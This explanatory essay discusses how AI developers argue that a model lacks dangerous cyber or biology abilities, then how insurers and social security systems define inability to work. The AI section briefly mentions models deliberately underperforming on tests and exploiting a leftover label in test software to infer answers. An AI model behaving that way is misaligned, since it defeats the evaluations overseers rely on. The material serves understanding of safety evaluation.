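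To make an inability argument, a red team (people who look for ways to misuse a system) lists the routes by which the system could cause harm. For each route, they design a *proxy task*, a safe task that the system should be able to do if it could follow the route. The developers then try to get the system to succeed, if necessary by *fine-tuning* it (training it further) on examples of people doing the task. If it still fails, they infer that it can't follow that route. If it can't follow any of the routes, they conclude that it can't cause the harm.

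The conclusion depends on five premises:

| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The red team found the routes that a determined attacker would find | An attacker combines the model with other software in a way nobody on the team considered |
| A system that fails the proxy task can't follow the real route | The system fails because of something that an attacker could avoid |
| The system really does fail the proxy task, even after fine-tuning | A faulty marker rejects correct work |
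| Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability | The developers used too few examples, or the system could succeed only by a different method from the one in the examples |
| The system will remain unable for as long as people use it | Someone trains it further, or gives it better tools |

If any of these is false, the system may still be harmless, but failing the test does not show that it is. A system might also underperform on purpose, and then no number of failures would show that it lacks the ability.

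The second premise is easy to get wrong, because a good proxy task has to be something the attacker can't do without. One of the example tasks from Clymer and colleagues is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs, using a browser. It is supposed to show whether a system could survive on the internet by earning money. A model that reads web pages badly would fail, but it might still earn money through services that programs can connect to directly. (Clymer and colleagues present their examples only as illustrations.)

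An inability argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is 77%. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, a developer would need to be about 99.8% sure of each premise. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a system is in use. An argument with a 23% chance of having a false premise can't show that the risk is that low unless there are other reasons to think harm is unlikely.

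For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a *margin of safety* by testing the system on easier versions and components of the dangerous task. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, fails even at the easy versions, so small improvements in tools won't make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues consider inability arguments practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as systems improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

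### From a claim about cyber risk to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. The top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and each step below it replaces a broad claim with a more specific one. One branch goes like this:

1. **Type of attack.** The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. This branch deals with conventional attacks.
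2. **Risk model.** The developer specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, a data analyst or engineer with little security knowledge uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The claim is that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
3. **Proxy tasks.** The tasks are *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them.
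4. **Test conditions.** Volunteers may attempt the exercises with the model's help, or the model may work as an agent with occasional hints from an evaluator.
5. **Evidence.** The results have to stay below the apprentice's level. The developer adds an independent review of the results and a record of the elicitation.

Most steps also need a supporting claim, such as that the list of risk models is adequate or that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also list *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. For example, evaluators may choose exercises that the model performs badly on because their company wants to release it. A hostile government may fine-tune the model on secret data that the evaluators don't have. Governments may also keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer never thinks to test them.

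Writing all this down makes disagreements easier to locate, but some supporting claims are still assumptions. For example, Goemans and colleagues offer no evidence that they have identified every cause of poor elicitation.

Another weak point is the advice to test at least the "easiest" risk models, on the grounds that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. This is reasonable for human attackers, but AI systems often fail tasks people find easy and pass harder ones. A model that handles login pages badly may still be very good at finding flaws in source code, so evaluators should include some difficult attacks too.

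The developer can't test novel attacks in advance, so the template requires it to watch for them, revise the safety case when they appear and take the system offline in an emergency. This part of the safety case depends on the developer's ability to react, not on the model's inability. This approach also doesn't work for a model anyone can download, since the developer can't withdraw the copies.

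### When a model gets most of the way through an attack

A serious attack on a company's network takes many steps, and a model can fail at the whole attack after completing a lot of them. Take an invented simulation with thirty steps, each of which depends on the one before. Evaluators give three models ten attempts each:

| Model | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing one attempt | Chance of failing all ten |
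|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds 90% of the time at each step | 8.6 | 4% | 65% |
| B succeeds 95% of the time at each step | 14.9 | 21% | 9% |
| C always completes fifteen steps and never the sixteenth | 15 | 0% | 100% |

Model A completes fewer than nine steps on average and will most likely fail all ten attempts, but it would finish about one attempt in twenty-four. An attacker who can run it a hundred times should expect about four successes. Halving the error rate per step, which is the difference between A and B, makes success about five times as likely, so the margin can be thin.

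Models B and C complete almost the same number of steps on average, but they differ in where their attempts end. B's attempts end at many different steps, which suggests that B is unreliable and would succeed if given more attempts. C's attempts always end at the same step, which is good evidence that C can't finish the attack alone. But C may be able to do the rest if a person who knows how to do that step helps it. C's failure is therefore very weak evidence that it can't help an attacker.

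Average scores on real tests can hide the same distinction. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. For each flaw, it gives credit for up to sixteen intermediate achievements, and full credit if any of five attempts gains complete control. A model could score 50% by getting halfway with every flaw and never succeeding, or by fully exploiting half of them, which is far more dangerous.

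### Safety cases since 2024

Researchers have since tried to make safety cases easier to reuse and update. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers usually specify what a machine will do before they build it, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases, and provide templates for recurring problems, such as showing that a new system is no worse than the process it replaces.

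They also want developers to link safety claims to current test results, so that the case changes with the system. This would help with products like Tally, whose owners may not control updates to the model inside, as Lee and colleagues note. Such links show when an argument is out of date, but they don't make a failed test stronger evidence.

Developers have also moved towards arguments that don't depend on a model being incapable of causing harm. Clymer and colleagues expected this to happen as models improved. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument from eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others concern how the models are likely to behave, or whether Anthropic could limit the harm if they behaved badly.

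Developers who still claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability often do so by comparing it with an earlier model. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This argument is sensible and takes little effort if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold and the evaluations measure the right abilities. If the verdict on Mythos 5 is wrong, every verdict that relies on it is unsupported.

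In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts a similar comparison for a later model, provided its lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. This condition matters because an attacker can make more attempts with a cheaper model. A test that every new model passes can't support a claim of inability, and thezvi complains that models have saturated Anthropic's tests of autonomy, which leaves the company relying on impressions.

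### Three possible verdicts

After testing for a dangerous ability, evaluators can reach one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | What the developer can argue next |
|---|---|---|
| Inability shown | The system fails suitable proxy tasks by a wide margin, after thorough elicitation | The system is safe because it can't do the harm |
| Ability shown | The system does the dangerous thing, or something very close to it, under controlled conditions | The system is safe only if safeguards or its own behaviour prevent harm |
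| Inability not established | The results are mixed, close to the threshold or too few, or the proxy tasks are doubtful | Nothing about ability either way until there is better evidence |

People tend to confuse the last verdict with one of the others. A company that wants to release a model may take "we have not shown that it can" to mean "it can't", and a worried reader may take "we can't rule it out" to mean "it can". OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra show how a verdict can change within a month.

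Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber abilities if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra could do either, but it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI still reported only "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

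On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the flaws in that test were already public, and Astra had apparently memorised some of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed to exploit the flaw in one task, then succeeded by recalling a different, documented flaw. OpenAI therefore built a new test from twenty serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

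The unreported flaws are the best evidence, because Astra can't have memorised them. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's published examples come from only a few kinds of software, so the company must have judged how far the results generalise. That judgment seems reasonable when a model has already done the hardest part of what the definition describes.

Once OpenAI had shown that Astra had the ability, it could no longer argue that the model was safe because it lacked it. Its case for releasing Astra relies on safeguards and on the model's behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of tests designed to get around its safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse are a reason for the further layers of monitoring. OpenAI also retired the capture-the-flag exercises it had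 used to assess the High level, because models had saturated them. By then, exercises of the kind Goemans and colleagues chose in 2024 were too easy to support a claim that OpenAI's best models lacked the ability.

### Astra's results in biology

The same model did badly on tests for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI gave it prediction tasks based on experimental data. It also ran three of the tasks on a "helpful-only" version of the model, so that refusals would not pass for inability. The tasks use different scales:

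| Prediction task | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether modified viral shells assemble | 0.60 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How mutations affect a protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Which viruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How viruses that infect bacteria mutate (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | Not given |

Astra fell short on all four tasks, in most cases by a wide margin. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the tasks are good proxies for the ability to do serious harm, and OpenAI makes only modest claims for them. It set most of the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. It says only that poor performance on the protein task "may indicate limited Critical capabilities". If someone could do serious harm without being good at these predictions, failing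 at them would not show that a system couldn't do it.

A task that OpenAI has since retired shows that a low score can be misleading. The model received five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, and had to say which would bind. Astra scored 0.0%, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random should give about 20%. OpenAI had not told the models that there was only one right answer, so Astra may have failed by choosing several candidates or none. Some earlier versions of the model worked out how many answers were right from a label that the testers had left in the software. When a model scores well below chance, evaluators have reason to inspect the test before drawing any conclusion about the model's ability in biology.

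### Two thresholds for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic also uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

"Treats as having" describes which safeguards Anthropic will apply. The phrase would fit a model that has clearly shown the ability, but also one where Anthropic can't rule it out. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, the company released the model with its third level of safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that calls for them.

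The CB-2 verdict is a claim of inability that depends on another comparison, this time with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in it. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts. This comparison is better than a bare score because it identifies the missing abilities and checks whether they are still missing. How long the verdict will last depends on what the weaknesses are. Thezvi reports that Anthropic attributed Claude Opus 5's limits in biology to unproductive checking of its own work and a tendency to overcomplicate tasks. If the weaknesses in Opus 5.5 are similar, a skilled user might correct them with better instructions, and METR would probably classify some of them as spurious failures.

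The original verdict on Mythos 5.1 is also hard for outsiders to check. MCNAIR, in a review on the forum LessWrong, points out that the verdict depends heavily on tests that people have to run. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dates from May 2026. Tests with human experts can be more realistic, but other researchers can't easily repeat them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) does say that outside evaluators, including METR, tested the newer model before its release.

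### Should developers assume the worst?

When inability is not established, the developer still has to decide whether to add safeguards. Suppose that safeguards cost legitimate users an amount C, that they would prevent a harm of size H, and that p is the probability of this harm without them. The safeguards are worth having if

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

If the harm from a dangerous model would be a thousand times the cost of safeguards, the developer should add them whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 0.1%. A few failed tests can't push the probability that low, so the developer should act as if the model were dangerous while continuing to test it. This is the basic case for precautionary thresholds. Goemans and colleagues also recommend setting thresholds conservatively because attackers may get more out of a model than the evaluators did. OpenAI took a precautionary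 approach before it had any results, planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity.

The objection is that such thresholds overstate the risk. Causing harm takes motive, materials and practical skill as well as the ability that a proxy task tests. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, access to language models did not significantly help novices complete a laboratory procedure. Caution can also accumulate unnoticed, because each step may look sensible by itself. If evaluators set the pass mark at half the dangerous level, assume that attackers will do twice as well as they did, and then double the estimate again, they have overstated the danger eightfold.

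Precaution has drawbacks. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards can slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring riskier work such as virology. Anthropic evidently thought most of the blocks weren't worth the trouble they caused, though the cut doesn't prove that 85% of them were mistakes.

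The objection is strongest against thresholds that build caution into the verdict without saying so. If a developer says that a model "has" a dangerous ability when the developer has only failed to rule it out, readers can't tell how likely the danger is, and they may stop believing the warnings when nothing happens. OpenAI avoided this on 7 August by announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level and listing its precautions separately. Someone who thought the precautions excessive could then argue against them without disputing the test results.

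## How do insurance and social security separate inability to do one job from inability to work?

A surgeon whose hands have started to shake may be unable to operate but still able to teach, see patients in a clinic or review medical records. Whether she gets a disability benefit depends on how her insurer or government defines disability. Under an *own-occupation test*, she counts as disabled if she can't do the main duties of her own occupation. Under an *any-occupation test*, she counts as disabled only if she can't do any of the occupations in a stated range. Some schemes instead assess how many hours she could work, or whether she can do everyday things such as dressing herself.

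A hypothetical 52-year-old surgeon earned $400,000 a year and spent most of her working week operating. She now has a permanent tremor and can no longer operate safely, but a medical school has offered her a full-time teaching job at $150,000.

### What insurance policies count as disability

A Commonwealth of Massachusetts report found that the state had no legal standard for disability in private insurance, and collected the definitions insurers used in 2009. Under the strictest, insurers pay only if the insured person can't do the main duties of any occupation. Read literally, this would exclude anyone who could sell tickets. Under a milder version, only occupations that suit the person's education, training and experience count. Own-occupation policies define disability as being unable to do the work the person did when the disability began, and own-specialty policies define that work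 as a recognised branch of medicine or law.

An occupation is broader than a job. Under several policies, the test isn't tied to a particular post, employer or location. A surgeon who can't cope with her hospital's rota but could operate at another hospital can still do her occupation.

Policies also differ in how much of the occupation a person must be unable to do. Many refer to its "material and substantial duties", and a surgeon who can't operate can't perform the most important one. Others require that the person be unable to perform "each and every duty". On a literal reading, the surgeon wouldn't count as disabled even for her own occupation, because she can still talk to patients before an operation. Massachusetts tells insurers to avoid the phrase in individual policies because it is hard to understand, but some insurers still reported using it.

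If the surgeon accepts the teaching job, another distinction becomes important. The American Medical Association's *Evaluating a disability policy* describes a "true" own-occupation policy, which pays in full even if the doctor moves to another occupation, and a "modified" one, which pays in full only if she isn't working. It calls the modified version the most prevalent. Leaving partial benefits aside, the surgeon would get the following:

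| Test in the policy | If she doesn't work | If she teaches |
|---|---|---|
| True own-occupation | Full benefit | Full benefit |
| Modified own-occupation | Full benefit | No full benefit |
| Any occupation that suits her education, training and experience | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Any occupation at all | Nothing | Nothing |

One plan may use both own-occupation tests. In Boston University's *Definition of Disability*, surgeons and other medical professionals count as totally disabled if they can't do the duties of their regular occupation and are receiving regular medical care. Sports coaches, police officers and various other staff must also not be working for pay in any other job. If a surgeon and a coach both became unable to do their regular occupations and took paid office jobs, only the surgeon would still count as totally disabled.

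Some any-occupation policies set a minimum pay for the jobs they consider. The Massachusetts report quotes one that counts an occupation only if it replaces at least 60% of previous income. For the surgeon, that is $240,000, which is more than the teaching job pays, so the job wouldn't count against her. Another policy counts any suitable job that could pay more than the benefit percentage multiplied by previous earnings or the policy's maximum benefit, whichever is lower. If the benefit percentage is 60% and the maximum is $10,000 a month, the lower amount is $120,000 a year. The teaching job pays more than that, so her claim fails.

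### Partial disability

Many people can do part of their old work, or do it for part of the week. In the policies the Massachusetts report covers, *partial disability* usually means a reduction in hours, duties, pay or total income, and the thresholds vary widely. One policy requires that the person be unable to work more than 20 hours a week, and another requires a loss of at least 20% of monthly income. About 72% of group long-term policies issued in the state in 2009 covered some form of partial disability.

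Boston University's plan calls this *residual disability*. The person must be working, must have lost income, and must have lost at least 20% of their duties or working time because of the illness or injury. The benefit is then

lost income ÷ previous income × full monthly benefit.

If a coach's income falls from $100,000 to $60,000 and the full benefit is $5,000 a month, the plan pays $2,000 a month. Some policies treat very large losses as total, and the American Medical Association notes that losing more than 75% or 80% of income may bring the full benefit.

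A partial benefit avoids a sudden drop from full payment to nothing, and it makes a part-time return to work less risky. It also requires the insurer to measure how much income the person has lost, which is harder if their earnings varied before the illness.

### Policies that change the test after two years

Insurers often combine the tests in one policy. About 70% of the group long-term policies in the Massachusetts report start with an own-occupation test and later change to another. Of these, 99% change to an any-occupation test after the first two years. Among individual long-term policies, 61% change the test, about three-quarters of them to an any-occupation test and the rest to an own-specialty test.

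Suppose the surgeon has a group policy of this kind and stops operating in January 2026. She receives benefits for two years after any waiting period, because she can't do her own occupation. In 2028 the insurer asks whether she can do any work that suits her education and experience. She can teach, so the payments stop, although her hands have not improved. The two years give her time to retrain or find other work, and the stricter test after that keeps the insurer from paying benefits for decades to someone who could earn a good living in other work.

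Insurers can also decide claims without assessing whether the person can work. About 90% of individual long-term policies in Massachusetts include a benefit for permanent losses, such as the loss of sight or of the use of both hands. Australian insurers sometimes use an *activities of daily living* test instead of an occupation test. ASIC's *Holes in the safety net* (2019), a review by Australia's financial regulator, describes policies that pay only if the person is permanently unable to do two or three activities such as feeding, washing or walking. The surgeon can do all of these, and so can many people who will never work again.

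### The five steps of US Social Security

The US government's disability insurance has no own-occupation benefit. The law defines disability as inability to do any *substantial gainful activity* because of a medical condition that has lasted or is expected to last at least twelve months, or is expected to end in death. Activity is substantial if it takes significant physical or mental effort, and gainful if people do it for pay or profit. In practice, the government mainly looks at earnings. The monthly earnings threshold in 2026 is $1,690 for people who aren't blind.

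Officials then apply five questions in a fixed order and stop as soon as one of them settles the case. The Social Security Administration's *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025) sets out the order. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, counted where about 2.2 million first decisions from 2005 and 2006 ended:

| Step | Question | Who has to prove the point | First decisions that ended here |
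|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the applicant already doing substantial gainful activity? | Applicant | Local offices had already screened these cases out |
| 2 | Is the impairment severe, and does it last long enough? | Applicant | 17.3% denied |
| 3 | Does it meet or equal a condition on the official list? | Applicant | 13.8% allowed |
| 4 | Can the applicant still do their past work? | Applicant | 24.0% denied |
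| 5 | Can the applicant adjust to other work? | Social Security Administration | 26.0% denied, 18.9% allowed |

If the surgeon already has the teaching job, her claim ends at step 1, whatever her medical condition. If she isn't working, she passes step 2 because her tremor significantly limits basic work activities and will last. At step 3 she would receive an award, regardless of her age, education or experience, if her condition were as serious as those on the list. This is unlikely because she can still use her hands for most purposes. She passes step 4 because she can't go back to surgery. Her claim fails at step 5 because she can teach or review records.

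The steps reduce the effort of running the test. Medical evidence alone settled 31% of the first decisions in the table, at steps 2 and 3. The other 69% required comparing what the person could do with what some kind of work demands.

### Residual functional capacity

Before step 4, officials assess the applicant's *residual functional capacity*, which is the most the person can still do in a work setting despite their limitations. The assessment covers physical abilities, such as lifting, standing and using the hands, and mental ones, such as following instructions and coping with supervisors. Officials compare this same assessment with the demands of the applicant's past work at step 4 and with those of other jobs at step 5.

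Under a Social Security ruling from 1996, the assessment of the most someone can do ordinarily concerns work they could sustain for eight hours a day, five days a week, or on an equivalent schedule. Someone who can type accurately for an hour but then needs to lie down for the afternoon doesn't have the capacity for full-time office work.

For mental conditions, the regulation has officials rate how well a person functions in four areas: understanding, remembering and applying information; dealing with other people; concentrating and keeping up the pace; and adapting or managing oneself. Officials must consider whether the person can function independently and on a sustained basis, and how much supervision they need. Coping well in a sheltered workshop where a supervisor checks every task wouldn't show that a person could cope in an ordinary warehouse.

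### Past work and other work

At step 4, the Social Security Administration now counts as "past work" only jobs from the last five years that lasted at least thirty days. Until June 2024, it looked back fifteen years. The change makes step 4 more sensible for people whose skills have faded. If the surgeon had worked as a hospital administrator eight years ago, officials could have denied her claim under the old rule because she could still do that job. Under the present rule, they can't deny her claim at step 4 on that basis, although they may still consider administrative work at step 5.

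A claimant who can still do a past job can be denied benefits even if hardly anyone does that job any more. Pauline Thomas was a lift operator until her employer abolished her post. Officials denied her claim for benefits because they found that she could still operate a lift. She objected that such jobs no longer existed in significant numbers. In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), the US Supreme Court upheld the agency's rule that this doesn't matter at step 4, where officials decide only whether the person can still do the work.

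Step 5 requires that suitable jobs exist in significant numbers in the national economy, but they don't have to be vacant or near the applicant's home, and no employer has to be willing to hire the applicant. Someone may therefore be unemployed for years for health-related reasons and still not count as disabled.

The applicant has the burden of proof in the first four steps, but at step 5 the Social Security Administration has to show that there is other work the applicant could do. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an applicant therefore loses at step 4, where the issue is whether they can do their old job, but should win at step 5. The shift is limited, because the applicant remains responsible for evidence about their own residual functional capacity.

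### The vocational grid

Many step 5 decisions use tables called the *medical-vocational grid*. The grid gives a result for each combination of age, education, work experience and the heaviest work a person can do.

Suppose a warehouse worker can now do only *sedentary* work, which is mostly seated and involves little lifting. He finished secondary school but has no training that leads directly to a skilled desk job, and his old job gave him no skills he could use in one. Under the grid, he would count as disabled at 50 but not at 49, because the age groups are based on the assumption that people find it harder to adjust to new work as they get older. Officials have some discretion when a person is within a few months of the next age group.

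The grid therefore reflects both what a person's body can do and a judgment about who can reasonably be expected to start again in a different occupation. Maestas and colleagues note that awards jump at ages 45, 50 and 55 as a result. These age cutoffs are hard to defend medically, but they save officials from judging each applicant's adaptability separately.

The grid's categories concern physical strength, so they don't fit a condition like the surgeon's, which affects fine control of her hands. In such cases officials use the grid only as a framework and may ask a vocational expert which jobs the person can still do.

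The regulation in force in April 2025 kept the five steps and the use of age, education and work experience. According to press reports, the Social Security Administration worked during 2025 on a plan to give age less weight or none, and dropped it that November.

### How long the inability has to last

The twelve-month rule applies to the inability to work as well as to the illness. In *Barnhart v. Walton* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld the agency's view that a person with a long-lasting illness isn't disabled unless it keeps them from working for at least twelve months. Someone with a lifelong condition that keeps them from working for only eight months doesn't qualify.

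Applicants can apply before a full year has passed if their inability to work is expected to last that long. They have to stop substantial work, and benefits begin only after a five-month waiting period. Maestas and colleagues cite an audit of cases from 2006 in which a first decision took an average of 131 days. Cases that went to a hearing before a judge took 811 days in total.

An award isn't permanent, but the rules let people test whether they can work again. According to Maestas and colleagues, beneficiaries can earn above the threshold and keep their full benefits during a nine-month trial work period and for three further months. For the next three years, they receive benefits only for months in which they earn less than the threshold. Without such a period, people who tried to return to work and failed might lose their benefits.

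The government also reviews whether beneficiaries are still disabled, using different steps from those for new applicants. To end an award, it generally has to find that the person's condition has improved, so an official cannot end it just by judging the same evidence more harshly. Few people lose their benefits through these reviews. Of the disabled workers whose benefits ended in 2009, 8% no longer qualified, and most of those were earning too much. Nearly all the others had died or reached the age at which a retirement pension replaces the benefit.

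### Counting hours in Germany

Germany's statutory pension insurance asks how long a person could work each day under the usual conditions of the labour market:

| Hours of work the person could do per day | Ordinary result |
|---|---|
| Less than three | Full pension for reduced earning capacity |
| Three to less than six | Partial pension, half the full amount |
| Six or more | No pension |

The work can be in any occupation, so a roofer who can no longer climb but could do light indoor work for six hours a day gets no pension. It generally doesn't matter whether he can find such a job. But people who can work between three and six hours a day can receive the full pension if the part-time labour market is effectively closed to them.

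Germany used to protect people's own occupations more widely, but now does so only for people born before 2 January 1961. They can receive the partial pension if they can't work six hours a day in their own occupation or another they could reasonably be expected to accept. A skilled roofer born in 1960 may qualify because he isn't expected to accept just any unskilled job, but a roofer born in 1962 with the same injury doesn't qualify on that basis. Everyone covered will have reached the ordinary pension age by the middle of 2027, so the protection will end without any change in the law.

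Counting hours has the advantage of treating capacity as a matter of degree. The US test mostly gives a yes or a no, and someone who can work four hours a day may or may not be found disabled, depending on the details of the case. But doctors can't measure how many hours a day someone can work. They have to estimate it from symptoms, records and observation, and a half-hour difference near the six-hour limit may decide the claim.

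### Scoring activities in the United Kingdom

The UK's *Work Capability Assessment* covers ten physical activities and seven mental ones, without reference to any occupation. Each activity has descriptions worth 0, 6, 9 or 15 points, and the claimant gets the highest score that applies. A total of 15 points is normally enough to count as having limited capability for work. A second list sets out limitations so severe that claimants who have them needn't prepare for work either.

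Under manual dexterity, a person who can't pick up a £1 coin with either hand scores 15 points, and one who can't use a suitable keyboard or mouse single-handedly scores 9. The surgeon can pick up coins, so she scores nothing unless her tremor also makes computers unusable, in which case she scores 9 and still falls short. If she has also become so anxious that small unplanned changes make daily life significantly harder, she gets another 6 points, for a total of 15.

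Adding points across activities is reasonable because two moderate limitations can together make work impossible when neither would alone. The total is still only a rough guide to whether someone can work, because the test scores simple activities, such as picking up a coin, rather than the tasks of an actual job. Someone who scores 12 points might have limitations that rule out almost every job open to them, while someone who scores 15 might have a suitable job available.

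Assessors must also consider whether the claimant can do an activity reliably and repeatedly. This requirement is explicit in the rules for moving around, where a person who can cover 50 metres once, but can't repeat it within a reasonable time because of exhaustion or significant discomfort, gets 15 points. For other activities, assessors should not count an ability that a person can use only once, under the official guidance. Claimants with fluctuating conditions, such as multiple sclerosis, depend heavily on this rule because an assessor may meet them on a good day.

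In March 2025 the UK government proposed abolishing the assessment from 2028. The Universal Credit Act 2025 cut the health-related payment for most new claimants from April 2026 but left the assessment in place.

### Capacity and performance

Many disputes over disability arise because people confuse what someone can do under standard conditions with what they do in their own surroundings. The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health* (2001) separates the two. It gives a common language for describing health and disability, but doesn't decide who gets benefits.

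*Capacity* is the highest level of functioning a person is likely to reach in a standard environment, usually without help or special equipment. *Performance* is what the person does in their actual environment, with any equipment, help and obstacles present there. An assessor rates each on a scale from no problem to complete problem.

Suppose the surgeon's tremor makes it very hard for her to write in a standard test. At the medical school she dictates her notes to a computer and an assistant checks them, so she has no trouble producing reports. Her capacity for writing is low, but her performance in her job is good. Performance can also be lower than capacity. A person with HIV and no symptoms may be fully able to work but have no job because employers discriminate. Medical treatment would not solve that problem. Comparing the capacity and performance ratings helps to show whether the environment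 should change.

Disability schemes mix capacity and performance. At step 1 of the US test, the Social Security Administration checks whether the applicant is working, which is a matter of performance. Residual functional capacity is closer to what the WHO calls capacity, although it concerns ordinary workplaces, not a laboratory. The agency doesn't consider whether an employer might make adjustments for the applicant, such as different equipment or extra breaks.

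For this reason, someone may claim both that they are disabled and that they can work. Carolyn Cleveland lost her job after a stroke, received disability benefits, and sued her employer for failing to make reasonable adjustments. The employer argued that she had contradicted herself. In *Cleveland v. Policy Management Systems* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the claims could be consistent, because a person may be unable to work without adjustments and able to work with them, but that she still had to explain the apparent contradiction.

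### How often does the government get it wrong?

Researchers who want to count mistaken disability decisions need to know who is really disabled, and no test can determine that. *How Large Are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?* (Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust, 2004) instead compares the government's final decision, after any appeals, with whether applicants described themselves as disabled. The applicants were people in a long-running survey of older Americans who had applied for US disability benefits between 1992 and 1996.

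One study treats the government's decision and the applicant's own answer as two noisy measurements of whether the applicant is disabled, which nobody observes directly. It assumes that neither measurement is wrong more often in one direction than the other. On this assumption, about 20% of applicants who received benefits were not disabled, and about 60% of those who were denied were disabled.

At these rates, if 65 of 100 applicants eventually received benefits, 13 of the awards would be mistaken, and so would 21 of the 35 denials. The government would pay 52 of the 73 disabled applicants (71%) and 13 of the 27 who weren't disabled (48%). That would be a poor record for such a long and expensive procedure.

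The weak point is the assumption about self-reports. People who have applied for a benefit may exaggerate their limitations, or come to see themselves as more disabled than they are. If so, the method probably overstates mistaken denials and understates mistaken awards. Benitez-Silva and colleagues tested for such a bias in related work and couldn't reject the hypothesis that there was none. This gives the method some support but doesn't show that the bias is absent.

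### What applicants would have done without benefits

Maestas and colleagues asked how much people who received disability benefits would have worked if the government had turned them down. About half of the 2005 applicants who were finally denied had a job three years later, compared with about 13% of those who received benefits. Comparing the two groups can't answer the question, because they also differed in health, age and work history.

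A better comparison used applicants' luck in getting a lenient or strict examiner. Most offices used a computer program that gave each new case to the next available examiner. Leaving out the most extreme 1% at each end, examiners allowed between 17% and 64% of claims at first decision. Two very similar applicants could therefore get different decisions depending on which examiner was available.

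For each applicant, Maestas and colleagues calculated how often the assigned examiner had allowed other people's claims, and compared applicants within the same office. They accounted for the type of illness because some examiners specialised in certain conditions. After that, adding the applicants' age, previous earnings and other details hardly changed the results, as one would expect if examiners were assigned almost at random. The researchers used government records to find out who eventually received benefits and how much each person earned.

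An applicant whose examiner had an approval rate 10 percentage points higher was 2.3 points more likely to eventually receive benefits. The difference is small because appeals correct many first decisions. About three-quarters of the initially denied applicants who took their case to a judge eventually received benefits, although some had new evidence or had become sicker by then.

If this result is extended over the whole range of examiners, about 57% of applicants would receive benefits whoever handled their case first, about 20% would never receive them, and for the other 23% the outcome would depend on the examiner. Excluding the most extreme 1% of examiners at each end would reduce the last figure to about 11%.

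Among the 23% of applicants on the margin, employment two years after the first decision would have been 28 percentage points higher without benefits. Examiners who are 10 points more generous would therefore make about 23 more awards per thousand applications, and about six fewer people would be in work. The effect ranged from zero for the most severely impaired people on the margin to about 50 points for the least impaired.

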